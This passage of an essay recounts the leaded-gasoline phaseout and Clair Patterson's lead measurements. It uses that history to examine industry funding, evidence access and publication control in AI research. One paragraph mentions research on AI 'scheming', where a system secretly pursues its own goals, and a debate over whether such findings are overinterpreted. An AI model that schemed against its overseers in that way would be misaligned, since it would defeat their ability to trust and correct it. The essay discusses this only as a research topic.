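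The high-lead children had an average IQ of about 102, compared with about 107 for the others, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the parents' IQ and the mother's education. Teachers also rated more than 2,000 children without knowing their lead levels, and reported more distraction and disorganization in children with more lead in their dentine.

The study could not rule out every other difference between the families, and critics disputed its statistics. University and federal inquiries in the 1990s found errors but no scientific misconduct. The study also could not determine whether the lead in the teeth had come from gasoline, old paint or food.

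Between 1976 and 1980, government researchers measured lead in the blood of almost 10,000 people across the country for a national health survey. The average fell 37 percent, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per deciliter (Smith puts the drop at nearly 50 percent), while refiners more than halved the lead they put into gasoline. Blood lead fell in both adults and children, and in both cities and rural areas, which old paint could not easily explain. Manufacturers were also starting to use less lead solder in food cans, so gasoline did not account for the whole drop. But blood lead followed gasoline lead so closely that gasoline was the most likely main cause.

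### From the 1985 rule to the worldwide end

The Reagan administration had considered loosening the limits on lead, but in 1982 it tightened them. The old limit had applied to the average lead content of all the gasoline a refiner made, so refiners could put more lead into each leaded gallon as sales of unleaded grew. The new rule set a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline.

In 1985 the EPA calculated what a much deeper cut would cost and save. For 1986, in 1983 dollars, it estimated:

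| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |
| Savings on vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Medical care and special schooling for children | 600 |
| Less pollution of other kinds | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |

The benefits were about three times the cost, and the largest was savings on car maintenance. Many drivers had been putting cheaper leaded gasoline into cars with catalytic converters, and lead also corroded engines and exhaust systems. The EPA separately estimated almost $6 billion in benefits from lower blood pressure in adults, but that research was new and the case for the rule did not depend on it. The agency cut the limit to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986.

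Tilton writes that lead was gone from gasoline by 1987, but a small amount remained legal until January 1, 1996, when a ban that Congress had passed in 1990 took effect for road vehicles. Needleman gives the average blood lead of American children as 15 micrograms per deciliter in 1978, and it had fallen to 3.6 by the 1990s. Tilton reports that by 1991 the lead content of snow in Greenland had fallen by a factor of 7.5 in twenty years. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small piston-engine aircraft still used it.

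### How much Patterson contributed

*Ethyl lead gas history*, in Environmental History, describes independent research, once it emerged, as damning enough to support an international phase-out. In the United States, though, catalytic converters would have removed most leaded gasoline from the market as new cars replaced old ones, even if Patterson had never studied lead. Health research made the phase-out faster and deeper, but most of the research behind the later cuts concerned blood lead levels and lead's effects on children, which were not Patterson's specialties.

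Patterson's main contribution came earlier, when he made lead in the general population a subject that health officials had to investigate. Some of the best evidence for this comes from an opponent, Herbert Stokinger, a Public Health Service toxicologist and a friend of Kehoe's. In a 1965 letter to the editor who had published Patterson's conclusions, Stokinger called them "rabble rousing." But according to Nriagu, he also wrote that the article had provided the "requisite fire" for a large and necessary program of investigation.

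The Caltech Archives' *Guide to the Papers of Clair C. Patterson, 1937-1995* (1998) adds that people who lobbied for the Clean Air Act and the phase-out of leaded gasoline cited Patterson's research. Senator Muskie, who had questioned him in 1966, led the Senate's work on the 1970 law. Neither fact shows that Congress would have acted differently without Patterson.

His influence on food cans is easier to trace. In 1980 he and Dorothy Settle reported 0.3 nanograms of lead per gram in fresh tuna and 1,400 in canned tuna, more than 4,000 times as much. A government fisheries laboratory had found 400 in fresh tuna and 700 in canned, less than twice as much, because contamination had hidden how little lead the fresh fish contained. By 1993 American food companies had stopped using lead solder in cans.

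When the interviewer asked in 1995 whether environmental concerns had motivated him, Patterson answered, "Science, science, science!" He said he had measured contamination only because he wanted to find the natural level of lead, and that environmentalists among his friends and colleagues had used his work to get lead out of gasoline. A letter he sent with his revised manuscript in February 1965 partly supports this. He told the editor that the subject was outside his interests and that he would be relieved to stop.

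But in October Patterson wrote to Muskie and offered to testify. He also urged California's governor, Pat Brown, to act on lead in the air. The governor's office politely turned him down, so he wrote again the following March. This time he had help from Rudd Brown, a state official married to Harrison Brown. According to Tilton, she assured the governor's office that "Patterson is not a nut", and in July 1966 the governor signed a bill ordering the state to set air-quality standards.

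## How the case is applied to AI research and where the comparison fails

Most writers on AI who mention leaded gasoline use it to discuss something other than research funding. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, uses it to explain why trial and error, the usual method in engineering, may not be enough to make AI safe. Wentworth argues that a laboratory test could not have revealed the harm from leaded gasoline, because it would have had to run for decades and on a large scale. AI might likewise make people more stupid or aggressive so slowly that nobody would notice in time.

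Miller (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I*, an essay he republished in his newsletter Changing Lanes in 2026. Critics such as Alice Hamilton did see the danger in 1925, and the companies ignored them to make money. Miller concludes that AI developers should pay at least as much attention to people who warn of danger as to those who deny it.

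The record supports part of each account. Doctors at the 1925 conference predicted that the public would be poisoned slowly, but they could not demonstrate it. But Wentworth leaves out an option between a short laboratory test and decades of use, which is measuring exposure. Patterson measured how much lead had reached the sea, the snow and people's bodies, so he knew the exposure was large before anyone could show what it did to healthy people.

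Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, also use the case. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. They cite him as an example of how inventors deceive themselves. Weinstein's *AI and Gasoline* (2026) compares the spread of generative AI to the decision to use tetraethyl lead instead of safer alternatives because it was more profitable.

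Patterson himself rarely appears in these arguments. Wentworth, Miller and Weinstein mention neither him nor Kehoe.

### The comparison with tobacco

Writers who worry about who pays for AI research usually compare the AI industry with tobacco. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) recounts how American cigarette companies, after evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, promised in more than 400 newspapers in 1954 to cooperate with those who protected public health. They also set up a council that gave hundreds of millions of dollars to university scientists. Much of this research was good, but the people who chose the projects, often lawyers, turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. Most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco.

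Abdalla and Abdalla then looked for money from 14 large technology companies in the careers of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They counted direct grants and awards, and then any financial tie at all, including a student fellowship or an internship:

| | Direct funding, where known | Any tie, where known | Any tie, as a share of all professors |
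|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 125 of 267 (47%) |
| Professors with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 32 of 49 (65%) |

*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) repeats the 97 percent figure for ethics specialists without explaining that it leaves out professors whose ties were unknown. The figure probably overstates how common such ties are, because a single grant on a website was enough to count a professor as having them, while ruling them out required a fuller record. The share was 88 percent among AI professors in general, so the ethics specialists were not very different from their colleagues.

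These numbers show that ties were common, but not that they changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence universities. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits forced the companies to release their documents. Abdalla and Abdalla also admit that they chose tobacco partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction", and that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Leaded gasoline is a closer match than tobacco in that respect. It solved a real engineering problem, and Kehoe may well have believed what he said.

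*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how money can distort a field even if every scientist in it is honest. Scientists differ in their methods and in what they expect to find. A company can fund those whose approach tends to favor its product, without interfering in their work. With more money, these scientists publish more and win promotion. They later edit journals and review other people's papers, so their approach spreads. This happened in heart medicine, where drug companies funded researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective.

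A company can also pay for sound research that draws attention away from its products, as Coca-Cola did when it funded studies of obesity and lack of exercise. It can also influence how a study is designed. Most of the technology examples that Bak-Coleman and colleagues give come from social media, not AI. One is a study of the 2020 American election by Meta and university researchers, which found a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people stopped using the platform. The result was statistically significant by the usual test, but not after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. Such a correction is good practice, but Meta's researchers had used looser standards in papers about the platform's benefits, and testing harms more strictly than benefits makes any product look better.

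The closest parallel to Kehoe's "show me the data" rule comes from debates about regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that wait for strong evidence of harm may not get it, because companies control much of the information and disclose it selectively. The paper quotes a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against a California AI bill, and asks readers to guess which is which. It also reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose.

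The similar wording is weak evidence that the AI critics are right, since people also ask for proof when a danger is imaginary. Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since health officials with no stake in leaded gasoline also asked for evidence in 1925. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, and they want the first AI regulations to produce more of it.

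### Funding, access and the right to publish

A researcher can be independent of a company in three respects: who pays, who controls the evidence and who decides what to publish. Kehoe depended on the lead industry for his salary and for access to its workers. Patterson took oil money for years, but he collected his own seawater and snow and published what he found. At least until that money stopped, his access to evidence and his right to publish mattered more than who funded him.

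AI companies control more of the evidence than Ethyl did. Scientists could sample the Pacific without an oil company's permission, but only the company that runs an AI product can see how all its customers use it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists other information that outsiders lack, such as safety incident reports, the data used to adjust models and internal test results.

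Strauss and colleagues also examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly focused on adjusting and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. But the universities' share was only 6 percent, so commercial motives cannot explain most of the neglect. Universities may avoid these subjects because they lack the data or the subjects are hard to study.

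Companies also decide what their own researchers may publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee says that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. The source is anonymous and describes one company, but the account shows how review can affect research before anyone writes a paper.

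Outsiders who work with an AI company may face the same control. Strauss and colleagues write that university partnerships typically offer tightly restricted access, and that the company must approve what the researchers publish. The U.S. Bureau of Mines accepted a similar condition in 1924, when it let Ethyl approve the bureau's report on exhaust.

A company can also limit a study before it begins. In the 2020 election study, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Drugs, cars and aircraft have established systems of independent testing and mandatory disclosure, but in 2025 Strauss and colleagues saw no equivalent in AI development.

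### Patterson's instrument and his baseline

Patterson could challenge Kehoe because he had the better laboratory. AI researchers outside the industry are usually worse equipped than those inside it. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. No university has a comparable budget.

But an outsider can find a mistake in how others measure a leading model without building one. Patterson's advantage began with years of checking his own samples for stray lead. Measurements in AI research can go wrong in a similar way. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and others, which found that many benchmarks (the standard tests researchers use to compare models) meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it is. A company could therefore report progress on safety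 when its model had only become more capable. Outsiders can check for such errors using models that are open to the public, but not with a model that a company keeps to itself.

Patterson could also measure lead and compare it with a natural level. AI has no single dose, and its effects depend on what people ask it and how they use the answer. Researchers can sometimes use another baseline, such as what people could do with existing computer systems. Some people who want more evidence before regulation propose this comparison, which they call marginal risk. It works best for harms that have already happened, because researchers have no past cases from which to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

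Even for present harms, comparing users with non-users gets harder as a technology spreads. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe this problem in research on social media. Scientists can hardly find people who have never used it, so they ask users to stop for a few weeks. But a short break may not undo the effects of years of use, and people who stop still live among people who have not. The paper compares them to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. Kehoe's first control group, in Dayton, had the same fault. AI researchers may face this problem too as more people use AI, which is a reason to collect data early.

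### Companies that warn about their own products

Ethyl told the public that its product was safe, whereas AI executives often say that theirs could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at between 10 and 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him and contrast him with Midgley, who denied the danger. Some AI companies also publish evidence against their own products. Strauss and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on people who used its model Claude to commit recruitment fraud and develop malware.

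This openness makes it harder to portray an AI company as another Ethyl. But admitting a general danger in the future usually does a company less harm than publishing a specific fault in a product it sells now. Strauss and colleagues complain that company disclosures concentrate on malicious users and neglect harm from ordinary commercial use. Staff also disagree with their employers in public, which can damage their careers. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after she refused to retract research on problems with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

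Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that warnings of existential risk serve the industry. Tobacco companies asked for more research on present harm, whereas AI executives, he writes, talk about the end of civilization. He argues that this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He points out that some executives called for a pause on new language models in March 2023, but none of them paused. He has no document showing a plan, and he thinks executives more likely saw that the argument worked than agreed on it in secret.

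Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, that researchers without company funding were warning about superhuman AI years before these companies existed. They add that an executive's motive for mentioning a danger cannot show whether the danger is real. They also note that in 2015 Sam Altman of OpenAI called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but he left that threat out when he testified to Congress in 2023, which would have been an excellent opportunity to stress extinction if that was the strategy.

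The AI industry hasn't given up the older strategy either. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants governments to wait until they understand the marginal risks of AI. People with money in AI therefore exaggerate or minimize its dangers depending on what they want. A skeptical reader could assume that any bias in the lead industry's research made lead look safer, but with AI the reader has to ask which danger a company is talking about and what it would gain.

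### The interests of independent groups

Organizations that do not sell AI still need money. Transformer reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and researchers working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Much of the field depends on a small circle of donors who already believe that AI could be catastrophic. METR, for example, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, has hired people who used to work at Coefficient Giving, and its founder and several of its researchers came from companies that develop such models.

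Funding can select people and topics in this case too, because the process that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe can work without a product to sell. Researchers who expect AI to be dangerous may also read too much into odd behavior. Transformer quotes a paper that compares studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language experiments of fifty years ago. The ape researchers wanted to find language and overinterpreted what the apes did.

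Still, a donor who fears AI does not lose sales if a study finds that AI is safe. The more serious problem is that a few donors with similar beliefs can leave other questions unfunded. Strauss and colleagues, funded by three other foundations, studied the everyday commercial harms that donors worried about extinction might overlook.

AI companies also accept that a funder's interests matter when the funder is a rival. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Google dismissed critical research by a nonprofit, the Campaign for Accountability, because Oracle had funded it. The funding was a reason for suspicion, but Google could not tell whether the research was wrong without examining it.

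### Dissenters who were wrong

People remember Patterson because he was right. If the excess lead in his samples had come from his own laboratory, few people would now cite him as a model for independent scientists. His story therefore cannot show how often scientists who defy an industry, or the rest of their field, turn out to be right.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two counterexamples, though to make a different point. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, produced findings that others used in the 1960s to argue before Congress that smoking might not cause lung cancer. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cure for everything from cancer to heart disease. Both men were far more eminent than Patterson. To estimate how often dissenters are right, someone would have to list them before the outcome was known, including those now forgotten.

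The choice of industries has the same flaw. Writers compare AI with lead, tobacco and asbestos because those products proved deadly, and they seldom consider products that companies correctly called safe. Comparisons across many studies are better evidence of how funding affects research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research showing that studies paid for by drug and device makers report greater effectiveness than other studies, and that scientists with tobacco money were less likely to link secondhand smoke to lung cancer. These results are a good reason to expect some bias in research that AI companies fund, but they cannot show how large it is or which findings are wrong.
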